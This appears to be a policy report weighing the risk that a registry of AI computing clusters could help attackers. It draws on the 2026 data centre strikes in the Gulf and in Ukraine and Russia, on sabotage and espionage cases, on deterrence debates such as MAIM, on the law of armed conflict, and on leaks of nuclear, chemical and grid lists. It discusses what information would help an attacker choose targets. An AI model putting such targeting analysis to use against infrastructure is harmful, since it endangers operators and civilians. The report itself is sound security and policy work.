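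A registry's tenant field would have given Iran information that it probably lacked. An entry showing military use would have made a site a more attractive target and given Iran a better legal argument for striking it. If the entry listed only banks and shops, it might have removed a pretext, but it would hardly have deterred an attacker who wanted to disrupt those businesses. Entries could also go out of date quickly, because cloud customers can move their work between sites, as AWS advised its customers in the region to do after the strikes.

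Ten days after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that it attributed to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. United Daily News' *軍事攻擊…資料中心新風險* (2026), citing CNN, reports that the list included 29 technology sites belonging to companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. The list covered offices as well as data centres. Companies usually publish their office addresses, so much of the list could have come from their own websites.

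On 31 March, Iranian state media carried a further threat that named American companies including Apple, Intel, HP, Cisco and Dell, which are better known for devices, chips and network equipment than for running large cloud data centres. Whoever drew up the threat therefore seems to have chosen famous American names rather than ranked computing sites by importance. A registry would be of little use for choosing famous names, but it could greatly help a planner who wanted to do the most damage to AI development.

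The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, according to Georgia Tech. In late July Iran fired missiles at an Amazon site in Bahrain. Egypt Independent reported that by early August Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, one of them in Iran.

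The data centres attacked were mostly ordinary cloud sites. The Gulf project closest to a frontier cluster is Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Kahn writes that it would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Its developers first planned a campus of ten square miles. Iran has threatened it explicitly, and Martin writes that the project is reportedly under review. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. A confidential registry could not have hidden Stargate UAE, because the project's backers had publicised it before most of it existed.

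### Ukraine and Russia

Russia began a series of strikes on Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. On 23 September it destroyed a Kyiv site belonging to MiroHost, which rents out servers and registers internet addresses. By early October Russian attacks had damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Morales (2026) reports in *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* that 100,000 households lost their connections and that companies were moving data abroad.

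Russia's defence ministry gave a military reason for nearly every strike. It claimed that one Kyiv data centre processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, that a second was a main exchange point for the Ukrainian defence ministry's internet traffic, and that a third carried the security services' international communications. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, lists these claims and reports a later strike, on 2 December, on a data centre in Dnipro, which the ministry said handled intelligence and satellite images.

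The military explanation comes from Russia, the attacker. President Volodymyr Zelensky rejects it and says that ordinary life is the target. If Russia's claims are true, it knew something about the tenants that the companies would not have advertised, and it probably learned this from spies or intercepted communications. If they are false, it needed only the addresses of hosting companies, many of which publish them to attract customers. Either way, the addresses were easy to find, so a leaked registry would have helped Russia most if it recorded which customers used which building.

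Ukraine replied with drone strikes on Yandex data centres, hitting one at Sasovo, in Ryazan region, on 8 October and then one at Kaluga. DSnews.ua's *"Добрі" дрони поцілили уже в третій дата-центр "Яндекса"* (2026) reported on 11 October that drones had hit a third, at Vladimir. A senior official who knew of the operation told journalists that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could carry out such attacks, according to a report on the Armenian site mitk.am (2026).

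It is less certain what Ukraine was aiming at in Sasovo. The data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a plant that makes precision machine tools and says it supplies Russia's defence industry. Britain has had sanctions on the plant since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* says the target could have been the plant, the data centre or both. Strikes on two more Yandex sites within days make it likely that Yandex was a target of the campaign, but they do not show what the drones at Sasovo were meant to hit. If the target was the plant, the first and most damaging example of an attack on AI supercomputers may have been partly due to the data centre's location.

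Yandex first acknowledged only an "incident" and problems with its power supply. It and the state-controlled bank Sberbank later confirmed that Ukraine had hit their sites in the Ryazan, Kaluga, Vladimir and Saratov regions, according to *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Yandex kept two of its three AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, at Sasovo and the third, Galushkin, at Vladimir. Tom's Hardware judged from the size of the fire that the two at Sasovo were unlikely to have survived, but Yandex had not disclosed whether they had. Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher, said that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but he inferred that it was significant because two of the data centres were still offline.

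The three machines run on Nvidia A100 chips, which American export controls make hard for Russia to replace. They are also far from the frontier. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the TOP500 in 2021 and would rank 101st now. The attack shows how an enemy might treat a frontier cluster, although Russia had none.

Ukraine could find all of these sites without a leaked list. In 2022 the governor of Ryazan region publicly described the Sasovo complex and its tens of thousands of servers. Yandex called it the company's largest data centre, and Martin cites a Yandex web page for the location of the supercomputers. Ukraine could therefore even choose which site to hit first from open sources.

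LB.ua used open data to count 12 large data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the internet company VK, and found that Ukraine had attacked six of them in October. One of the six was a VK site near St Petersburg. CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) reported VK's claim that its services were running normally, and called the site the fifth Russian data centre attacked in less than two weeks. TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* reported that the October strikes also affected a facility linked to the Federal Tax Service.

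This campaign seems to weaken the earlier distinction between a saboteur who needs one site and an armed force that needs nearly all of them. Ukraine could cause widespread disruption by working through half of a list that journalists had compiled from public information. LB.ua attributes this partly to Russia's greater centralisation, since a few companies provide online services to much of the economy. An attacker who understands that would need a complete inventory only to cut off a country's whole computing capacity, which nobody has yet tried to do.

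By contrast, MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, estimated that the destruction of its Kyiv site affected about one customer in twenty, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The company had reserved enough capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to take over, and had paid to roughly double its computing capacity. In the formula for added risk, reserve capacity reduces H, the harm from a successful attack, whether or not the attacker has a list. It protects data and services much better than it protects a frontier cluster, whose value lies in the chips. A developer can copy a model's weights to another country cheaply, but a second cluster of the same size would cost billions.

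### Plots by individuals and small groups

A lone saboteur has fewer ways to gather information than an army, so an official list could matter more to him. Seth Pendley, a Texan, planned to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. The FBI arrested him in April 2021 after he tried to obtain explosives from an undercover agent. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten years in prison.

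According to the US Justice Department, Pendley had sent an informant a list of data centre addresses. He also believed that the servers he wanted to destroy served the FBI, the CIA and other federal agencies. He had therefore picked out locations and formed a view of who used them without any government register. That view could motivate him even if it was wrong, and the CIA's use of Amazon's cloud had been in the news for years.

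The Justice Department did not say in its announcement where the addresses came from. They could have come from property records, websites or a leak. In 2018 WikiLeaks published a confidential 2015 Amazon document listing the addresses of more than 100 of the company's data centres. There is no public evidence that Pendley used it. But the leak complicates the comparison between having a registry and not having one, because operators already keep lists of their own sites, and those lists can leak too.

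A plot against the power grid provides better evidence of where attackers get their information. In February 2023 the FBI arrested Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, and Sarah Beth Clendaniel for plotting to attack electrical substations around Baltimore. Russell was later sentenced to 20 years in prison and Clendaniel to 18. Prosecutors showed that Russell had posted links to open-source infrastructure maps that included the locations of substations.

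This case is the best evidence for the critics of registries, even though no official list was involved. The plotters used a map on which someone had already gathered the locations, instead of searching separate records. A published compute registry would be convenient in the same way, but Russell could not have seen one kept in a protected file. A saboteur who wants a ready-made map of AI data centres can already use Epoch AI's.

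An arson attack in Berlin set off a wider argument in Germany about such data. On 3 January 2026 arsonists attacked power cables in the south-west of the city and cut off about 45,000 households, some for several days. A letter claiming responsibility in the name of the Vulkangruppe, a far-left group, complained about AI's energy use, among other things. Alexander Dobrindt, the interior minister, argued that Germany published too much about its infrastructure and should cut back its transparency rules. The Bundestag passed a law on the protection of critical infrastructure later that month.

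Dobrindt's argument depends on what attackers could do with published data, so the arson is weak evidence for it unless the arsonists used such data. People who live in a city can find some of its cables by walking past them. Withholding the data would also make it harder for builders to avoid digging through cables. The cables that feed a data centre also run outside its fence, which is another reason to keep power connections out of a compute registry.

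American officials and companies have become more worried about such attacks since the Gulf strikes. Security professionals interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) said the FBI has increased its contact with data centre operators. On 29 April experts told a House of Representatives subcommittee that the federal government needed to do more to prevent attacks. Someone had also fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a data centre. That attacker needed to know the official's position on the data centre and his home address, neither of which a compute registry would contain.

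According to the same report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had set out to study how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the partial government shutdown stopped the work. The agency is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that helps companies protect essential services. Jarnecki and Sylvia similarly complain that most governments do not know in detail which essential services depend on which cloud sites, or where those sites are.

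A government that wants to protect a whole system of data centres needs to know every site, even though attackers need to know of only one famous building. A registry could therefore lower an attacker's chance of success if the custodian used it to warn operators, place air defences or arrange backup capacity, which would make the added risk in the formula negative. But this benefit depends on someone acting on the list, which might not happen during a shutdown, and the FBI already talks to the big operators without a registry.

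### Espionage

Documented cases of spying on AI companies involve people and networks far more than buildings. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account while working with companies in China. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine.

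Ding had access because Google employed him, so a list of site addresses would not have helped him. A registry that recorded the number and type of each company's chips and how they were networked would come closer to what he took, but it would still be a summary. Google's files explained how to build such a system, and no proposal for a registry asks operators to declare that information.

A second case also began away from any data centre. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Again, the attacker would have had no use for a data centre's address but could have used a list of employees.

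A spy might need a site's location to get near it, for example to recruit a technician or tamper with an equipment delivery. He could find the locations of the largest clusters in the news, and a registry would help him mainly through its tenant field. Successful spying of this kind is the least likely to become public, so the known cases may overstate the share of spying done through company networks.

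### Why the absence of a known case proves little

There is no evidence in these cases that an attacker used an official register of data centres to choose a target. In some, such as the attacks on the Yandex sites, public sources would have been enough. In others, such as those in the Gulf, the source of the attackers' information is unknown. This is mildly reassuring, but there are two reasons not to give it much weight.

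Few registers of large AI computing sites exist. The United States never completed its permanent reporting rule, and the Gulf strikes hit countries with no known public register of AI clusters. Russia keeps a register of data centres, but it is not public. Ukrainian intelligence could in principle have obtained it without outsiders knowing. Military planners do not publish their sources, and even a court case may not reveal where a defendant got his information, as happened with Pendley.

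A calculation shows how little the silence is worth. Let r be the share of attacked sites for which the attacker could have obtained an official register, u the chance that he used the register when he could, and d the chance that its use became public. The chance of seeing no known case in N attacks, if they are independent, is:

(1 − r × u × d)^N

The counts above give at least five data centres in the Gulf region, sites of at least eight companies in Ukraine and six sites in Russia, so N is roughly 20. The other values are invented. If r is 0.1, u is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the chance of no known case is 0.995^20, or about 90 per cent. With these values, attackers could use registers half the time they had the opportunity, and the public would still most likely have heard nothing. If that rate of use and no use at all seemed equally likely beforehand, the absence of known cases lowers the probability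 of the first only from 50 to about 47 per cent.

If every country kept a register that attackers could obtain (r = 1) and the other values were unchanged, the chance of no known case would fall to about 36 per cent, and the same person should lower the probability they assign to the first possibility to about 26 per cent. The absence of known cases will become stronger evidence as governments create registers, but they will have taken the risk before they have that evidence.

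The successful attacks on publicly known sites are stronger evidence than the silence, because they limit how much a register can add to an attacker's chance of success. That chance cannot exceed 1, so if it is s_open without the register, the register can raise it by at most 1 − s_open. If an armed force already has an 80 per cent chance of hitting a well-known data centre, again an invented figure, a register can add at most 20 percentage points at that site, and only if the attacker obtains it. Listing an address that is already public would add much less.

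This ceiling applies only to sites that attackers can already find. The record of attacks cannot include data centres that attackers looked for and missed, or never knew about. For those missing sites, s_open may be close to zero, and a register could greatly raise the chance of a successful attack. LB.ua's count has the same limitation, since it works from the 12 sites that appear in open data. The attacks of 2026 are therefore good reason to think that a register would add little danger to places like Sasovo or Stargate UAE, but they are not comparable evidence about a cluster in an unmarked building or one whose tenant is secret.

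## Whether known locations invite or discourage attacks between states

A government has a reason to hide its frontier clusters from rival states, because an armed force cannot hit a site it has not found. But some writers on deterrence think that hidden clusters would frighten a rival more than visible ones, and that a frightened rival is more likely to attack. Whether secrecy makes an attack more or less likely affects how closely a custodian should guard a registry, and whether it should ever show the entries to another state.

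### Two opposed arguments

The case for concealment has four premises:

1. A rival may want to destroy frontier clusters, to stop a competitor from pulling ahead or to win a war.
2. The rival cannot strike a cluster without knowing where it is.
3. A government can keep the location secret at a tolerable cost.
4. The secrecy does not itself make the rival more likely to attack.

If all four hold, each secret address makes a successful attack less likely. Karl Mueller of RAND lists concealment among the ways to make an attack look futile, along with active defences, stronger buildings and spare capacity. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection on competition between the United States and China.

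The best-known case for visibility comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument runs:

1. A state that expects a rival to gain sole control of superintelligence, or to build it and lose control of it, will see a threat to its own survival.
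2. It can sabotage the rival's project, with methods that range from covertly spoiling training runs to destroying data centres.
3. Because each state knows this, each has reason to avoid the projects most likely to provoke sabotage.
4. States that can see each other's projects need not assume the worst or attack on suspicion.

The three men call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). According to Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they want governments to build data centres in rural areas, where a rival could hit them without killing civilians. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways a rival could take for drastic escalation. They also want states to verify locations and inspect data centres with the help of AI.

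Proponents of MAIM agree with critics that knowing a site's location makes it easier to attack, but they consider this exposure useful because a state that leaves its sites open to attack reassures its rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates the prediction that states will threaten sabotage from the recommendation to make that standoff more stable and more likely. A government could accept the prediction but reject the recommendation and hide its clusters.

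### What a rival would have to see

A small model shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a state believes with probability p that its rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough. An attack would succeed with probability s. Success would prevent a loss L if the danger is real, and the attack would cost C in retaliation and escalation either way. The state gains by attacking if:

p × s × L > C

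With invented values of 100 for L, 20 for C and 0.8 for s, a state that puts p at 0.3 attacks, because 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 is 24, which is more than C. If concealment cuts s to 0.5, the result falls to 15 and the state does not attack. Perfect visibility would also reduce attacks, because the state would see that there was no danger in seven cases out of ten and would attack only in the other three.

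The result changes if the state initially puts p, the probability that the danger is real, at 0.2. Without further information it does not attack, because 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 is only 16. Perfect visibility would cause it to attack in the one case in five where the danger is real. Visibility therefore prevents attacks by a state that was already suspicious enough to strike, but can provoke an attack by a state that was not. Supporters of MAIM would answer that a state under observation is less likely to begin the dangerous project.

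Disclosing a site's address raises s, unless the site is already public, but hardly changes p. Lowering p would require the rival to know what the machines are doing, which is much more sensitive information, as Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection as Mueller. Civilian and military AI look almost identical from outside, so inspectors would need access deep enough to expose algorithms, training data and military weaknesses. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control.

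A complete list of clusters and their capacities would still offer a rival state some reassurance by ruling out a huge project at a secret site, but only if the rival saw the list and trusted it. A national registry that a government keeps to itself does not reassure other states, so the argument for visibility supports an exchange of declarations between rivals but gives little support to an ordinary domestic registry.

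### RAND's objections and the reply

In his essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr summarises an early critique of MAIM that he wrote with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. A state might also keep racing in the hope of finishing before an attack. The result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

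His weakest argument is that an attacker could reach too few targets. An attacker could delay one project without hitting the whole industry, and covert sabotage may not require missiles. The doubt about intelligence is more serious, and a registry would do little to remove it.

Arnold argues that the chips, computing power and data centres a registry would record can all mislead. American officials might see China stockpiling chips and prepare sabotage when China was only setting up a national cloud service. They might also miss a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold also expects states to spread false information about their progress, and he notes that spying on a rival's project is hard to distinguish from stealing it.

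Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to treat AI research that runs without human involvement as the main trigger for sabotage, and to clarify the limits through continuing talks. They think it would take months or years to get from such research to superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. If a rival refuses transparency and fortifies its sites despite warnings, they would see this as confirming hostile intent.

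Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify parts of its AI infrastructure, yet learn as much as possible about Chinese projects. American intelligence would find that much harder if China also hid parts of its infrastructure.

Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximise both its protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. He adds that most ways of protecting AI sites give a state little offensive power and so should not alarm a rival much. This argument is most convincing for spare capacity, which makes an attack less likely to stop a project and hides nothing. It is weaker for concealment, which denies the rival information that might have reassured it.

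### The nuclear comparison

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, they agreed to give each other the coordinates of their nuclear missile silos and to keep those coordinates from the public. Neither revealed where its submarines were on patrol. Each could check how many nuclear weapons the other had without being able to destroy them all.

Each side knew where the other's silos were and neither attacked them, but hidden submarines explain this peace better than the silos' visibility does. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the RAND collection, points out that a disarming attack would have to find and destroy several submarines at the same moment, along with mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance. Governments could accept exposed silos because they could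 retaliate without them.

Unlike missile silos and submarines, data centres cannot strike back if they survive an attack, so any threat of retaliation has to come from the owner's armed forces. Mueller thinks such a threat may discourage a large attack on American infrastructure, but he expects a limited or deniable attack to be harder to deter.

A navy can move a submarine after an enemy has spotted it, but an operator cannot move a data centre. Engineers built missile silos to withstand anything short of a nearby nuclear strike, but drones were enough to disable Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat. There are also few frontier clusters, so losing one or two could set a developer back badly.

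Finally, a state learns less from a rival's declaration of its computing clusters than from a declaration of its missile silos. A silo has one purpose, so counting silos tells a state most of what it wants to know, but a count of clusters does not show which ones an army uses. Most data centres serve civilians, who would suffer from an attack meant for a military user.

More fundamentally, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the nuclear logic. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could expect a first strike to succeed, whereas MAIM requires each side to remain able to carry one out. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM instead to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison does not support making sites visible, because in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian enrichment plants even though international inspectors had been visiting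 them for years.

### The price of secrecy

Hiding a cluster is riskiest for a state that has agreed with its rivals to declare its clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Besides checking the declared work, states would have to account for all use of known data centres and make sure that nobody had hidden another one or a large scattered collection of chips. If a state refused to cooperate, others might presume it had broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

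Without such an agreement, a rival that discovers an unlisted cluster learns only that the cluster exists. With one, it learns that the declaration was false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival first thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the other state was cheating. Suppose also that a cheating state would have an undeclared cluster 80 per cent of the time, and an honest one 10 per cent of the time, through a clerical error or a disputed definition. After finding one, the rival should put the chance of cheating at:

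(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

In the earlier model, the state attacks once p passes 0.25. If it treats cheating as a sign of a dangerous project, a single discovery of cheating could raise p far above that threshold. An honest mistake in a shared registry, if mistaken for cheating, could therefore do more harm than having no registry. This is a good reason to let states correct their declarations without penalty.

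Hiding a frontier cluster from a determined rival would also be hard. Baker, Kulp and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, all of which could help uncover a secret site with little new technology. They admit that nobody knows how well these methods would work, because much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The case for concealment is stronger for a small group of linked buildings with few staff.

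### When a data centre is a lawful target

A state that attacks a data centre will usually claim that the building was a military objective. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a military objective must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States are not parties to the protocol, but the same test binds them as customary law, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains.

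For data centres, the test depends on what the armed forces are doing or will do at the site. Processing intelligence, supporting operational planning or running military AI would satisfy the first condition. A contract between an army and the building's owner would not, and neither would having once trained a model that soldiers now use. This limit protects many frontier clusters, but one training the model's next version for the army would lose that protection.

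The advantage to the attacker also varies. Destroying one of several copies of a military file achieves little, but destroying scarce AI chips that an army relies on could disrupt its operations. The prevailing view is that an attacker unsure of a building's use must treat it as civilian.

Military use makes the whole building a lawful target, but the attacker must still avoid excessive civilian harm. Governments disagree about which harm counts. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not weigh damage to civilian parts of the building that it cannot attack separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh this damage, including damage to any servers it can identify as purely civilian. Under either view, inconvenience such as losing access to a banking app does not count.

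Iran's justification for the March strikes fits this law badly. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Fars said the Bahrain strike was meant to find out what the site did for the enemy, but an attacker has to establish a building's military use before striking it. The American armed forces run Anthropic's Claude model on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence work, according to Fortune (2026), but no public evidence shows that they used these particular buildings.

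Vincent Boulanin, who researches military uses of AI, told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian and therefore unlawful to attack. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) more cautiously says that the public record does not establish whether the strikes were lawful. Iran later threatened whole American technology companies over their suspected support of intelligence work. That threat has an even weaker legal basis, because the legal test applies to each building and not to its owner.

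Article 58 of the protocol requires a defending state, as far as feasible, to keep civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives and to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. MAIM's advice to build in the countryside fits this rule. Mueller describes a conflicting tactic of putting likely targets near civilians so that an attack would risk wider escalation. Just Security suggests that armed forces use separate data centres, as South Korea does, or at least keep military work away from sites that serve banks and hospitals.

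### Strategic labels and military tenants

Article 52(2) has no category for "strategic" assets, so a registry that gave a cluster this label would not make it a lawful target. A study group of the International Law Association requires a close link between an object's contribution and the fighting, but under the US Defense Department's law of war manual the contribution need not be direct. On this looser reading, an enemy could still argue that a cluster contributes to the war because its owner's government calls it vital to defence. The claim would be weak, since the label describes the cluster's importance and not its use. A custodian can avoid the problem by listing every cluster above a capacity threshold without judging its importance.

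A registry entry that named an army as a tenant would strengthen an attacker's case that the site was a lawful target, and would make it harder to accuse the attacker of guessing. But government use of a server does not always contribute to military action, and Just Security gives the example of one that holds personnel records for park rangers. The attacker would also have to show that the entry was current and that the expected civilian harm was not excessive.

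Listing a site's tenants as civilian removes a pretext for attack only if the armed forces do not rent machines there under civilian names. If a rival found one hidden military tenant, it would have reason to doubt every other civilian entry. Moving military work to separate sites would keep those entries accurate and help the state meet its duty under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

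## How other sensitive lists have leaked or been misused

Governments have long kept confidential lists of nuclear sites, chemical plants and important parts of the power grid, and the United Nations has kept a list of hospitals in a war zone. Some of these lists have leaked, and others went to recipients who may have misused them. The official inquiries that followed are good evidence of how a list gets out, but they seldom show whether anyone used it to do harm.

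### A nuclear declaration published by mistake

In 2009 the United States prepared its first declaration of civilian nuclear sites and activities for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities worldwide. The law required the President to send the draft to Congress 60 days before it went to the IAEA, and Congress received it on 5 May. Two days later the Government Printing Office put all 266 pages on its website.

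The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Managing Sensitive Information* (2009) that the agencies that supplied the entries had handled them carefully. The Energy Department reviewed its part at three levels, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff hand-delivered theirs to the Commerce Department on a disc. Both agencies labelled the material "Official Use Only", meaning that only people who need it should see it.

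That label disappeared when Commerce combined the entries. The IAEA's software put the agency's label, "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive", on nearly every page, but it has no legal significance in the United States, and nobody added an American one. The State Department then described the draft as "Sensitive but Unclassified", a term unfamiliar to the House of Representatives officials who received it. The House parliamentarian read only the President's covering message and sent the document for printing because it was unclassified. A clerk had doubts, locked the draft in a safe and asked four offices for advice, but none told her to withhold it. The printing office's staff scanned the pages without reading them.

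Officials from the three agencies told GAO that the publication did not appear to have damaged national security, because most of the information was already public. The Energy Department asked its laboratories to review their security and did not increase it anywhere. No agency formally assessed the damage, because the agencies had already checked the draft for secrets and thought an assessment unnecessary. The finding of no harm therefore depends largely on statements from the officials who had approved the contents.

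The same officials maintained that the list was sensitive as a whole and should never have been published. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, was surprised that GAO accepted this view although the publication had done no harm (Aftergood 2009). His organisation had reposted the draft on its own website, so he had an interest in the answer. His argument that the locations were no secret, reported in eWeek's *U.S. Nuclear Information Leaked on GPO Web site*, was sound. The same article reports that the Energy Secretary, Steven Chu, was concerned about one uranium store, for which the draft went well beyond an address, identifying the building and the vault and including a diagram.

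Some of the figures were also new to competitors. Public records showed how much nuclear material some commercial plants were licensed to produce, but the draft showed how much they actually produced in a year. The exact chip counts in a compute registry would similarly improve on public estimates. Officials also worried that other countries could now look for gaps in the American declaration and press the IAEA to inspect more American sites, which would take inspectors away from countries of greater concern.

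The government could not fully withdraw the list. The printing office had printed more than 900 copies, and by December it had about 670 of them in a safe. GAO's staff still found the document on several websites in October, five months after publication.

According to GAO, the State Department now writes in its covering letter that nobody should print the declaration, post it online or otherwise make it public, and it puts an American label on every page. The printing office added a sensitivity field to its order forms and trained its staff, but the four agencies that prepared the draft never completed the agreement on labels that GAO had recommended. At the time of the mistake, federal agencies used more than 107 different markings for sensitive unclassified information.

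### Hackers and the chemical security files

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, for an anti-terrorism programme. Companies with dangerous chemicals above set amounts had to report what they held and where. Operators of high-risk sites also had to submit an analysis of their weaknesses and a security plan. The system therefore held real versions of the hypothetical "protected file of security plans" in the example of added risk.

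An intruder broke into a network device attached to the system in January 2024 and returned several times over two days. CISA noticed on 26 January and took the system offline. CISA (2024) wrote to the companies on 20 June that it had found no evidence that the intruder had got beyond the device or copied any data. CISA had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach. It still warned that the intruder might have accessed security plans, weakness assessments and personal details that companies had submitted since June 2007.

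The encryption makes theft less likely, so the case against theft does not depend only on CISA's failure to find traces of copying. However, CISA was investigating its own system and has not said who the intruder was or what they wanted. The files were exposed in the sense that the intruder came close to them, but there is no public evidence that the intruder read them or that anyone attacked a chemical plant as a result.

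The letter came 146 days after CISA noticed the intrusion. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that its own journalists had reported the incident in March. A plant can change its guard routines after a leak, but only if its managers know about it, so a custodian that waits five months to warn them loses most of the advantage of holding secrets that operators can replace.

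CISA also had trouble warning individuals. Companies had submitted names, dates of birth and sometimes passport numbers so that the government could check staff and visitors for links to terrorism. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* explains that the agency had no authority to collect these people's addresses and could not contact them. CISA asked the companies to pass on the warning or send the agency the contact details, and offered affected people 18 months of identity protection. Collecting less data usually reduces the harm from a leak, but a custodian needs at least one working contact for each entry.

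The age of the files matters as well. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, and the files were still there. Suppose, to invent a figure, that a custodian has a 1 per cent chance of a breach each year. If it keeps an entry for 16 years, as CISA could have done with the oldest submissions, the chance that a breach exposes that entry is:

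1 − 0.99^16 = 0.15

If the registry deletes the entry after three years, the chance of a leak falls to 3 per cent. Ending a reporting duty does not remove this risk. Trump's revocation of the American order on computing clusters, for example, would not by itself have erased any survey answers that companies had already sent to BIS.

In its public notice, CISA describes the emergency response and advises users to change any password they had reused elsewhere, but announces no lasting change to how it stores such files. McKernon and colleagues cite two precedents for secure storage, this programme and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Yet an intruder came close to reaching the programme's files, and the commission helped to prepare the declaration that the printing office published by mistake. The encryption may well have worked, so neither incident shows that the precedents are useless, but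 a registry that copied them would still carry some risk of a breach.

### A power grid study that reached the press

In early 2013 the chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the reliability of the American power grid, asked his staff to identify the most critical substations and simulate their loss. A senior official wrote that the result would be "a very nice road map" for someone planning an attack.

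The chairman wanted companies to improve their security, so he and his staff showed the study to people in the industry, federal officials and congressional staff. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Controls for Protecting Nonpublic Information* (2015) describes loose controls on this sharing. People in the industry signed 103 of the 106 non-disclosure agreements, and some federal officials and congressional staff signed nothing. Some Energy Department officials said they had received copies, but the chairman said that everyone had only watched a presentation. Someone took parts of the study out of the building on a portable device and a personal laptop without the required permission.

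In March 2014 the Wall Street Journal reported the study's main conclusion, that a coordinated attack on a small number of substations could cause blackouts across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Gov't says report on power grid threats mishandled* (2014). The newspaper did not print the list of substations. Earlier press reports had attributed information about the study to the chairman, who had left the commission by then. He denied releasing specific information but acknowledged discussing the weaknesses in general terms with at least one journalist. The inspector general's staff could not fully reconcile his account with that of his former colleagues, partly because his email account contained no messages from a key period in autumn 2013.

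Officials also disagreed about whether the study should be classified. In April, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of Internal Controls for Protecting Non-Public Information* (2014) reported that experts thought the commission should have classified at least one presentation from the start. In August the Energy Department ruled that the study was unclassified, and the same experts agreed. By then the commission's staff were calling their scenarios hypothetical, and the department's reviewers thought the worst outcomes required highly unlikely assumptions. Either the study had exaggerated the danger when the chairman presented it, or the commission played the danger down when it had to account for the leak. The inspector general accepted the ruling but remarked that the staff had discredited their own work.

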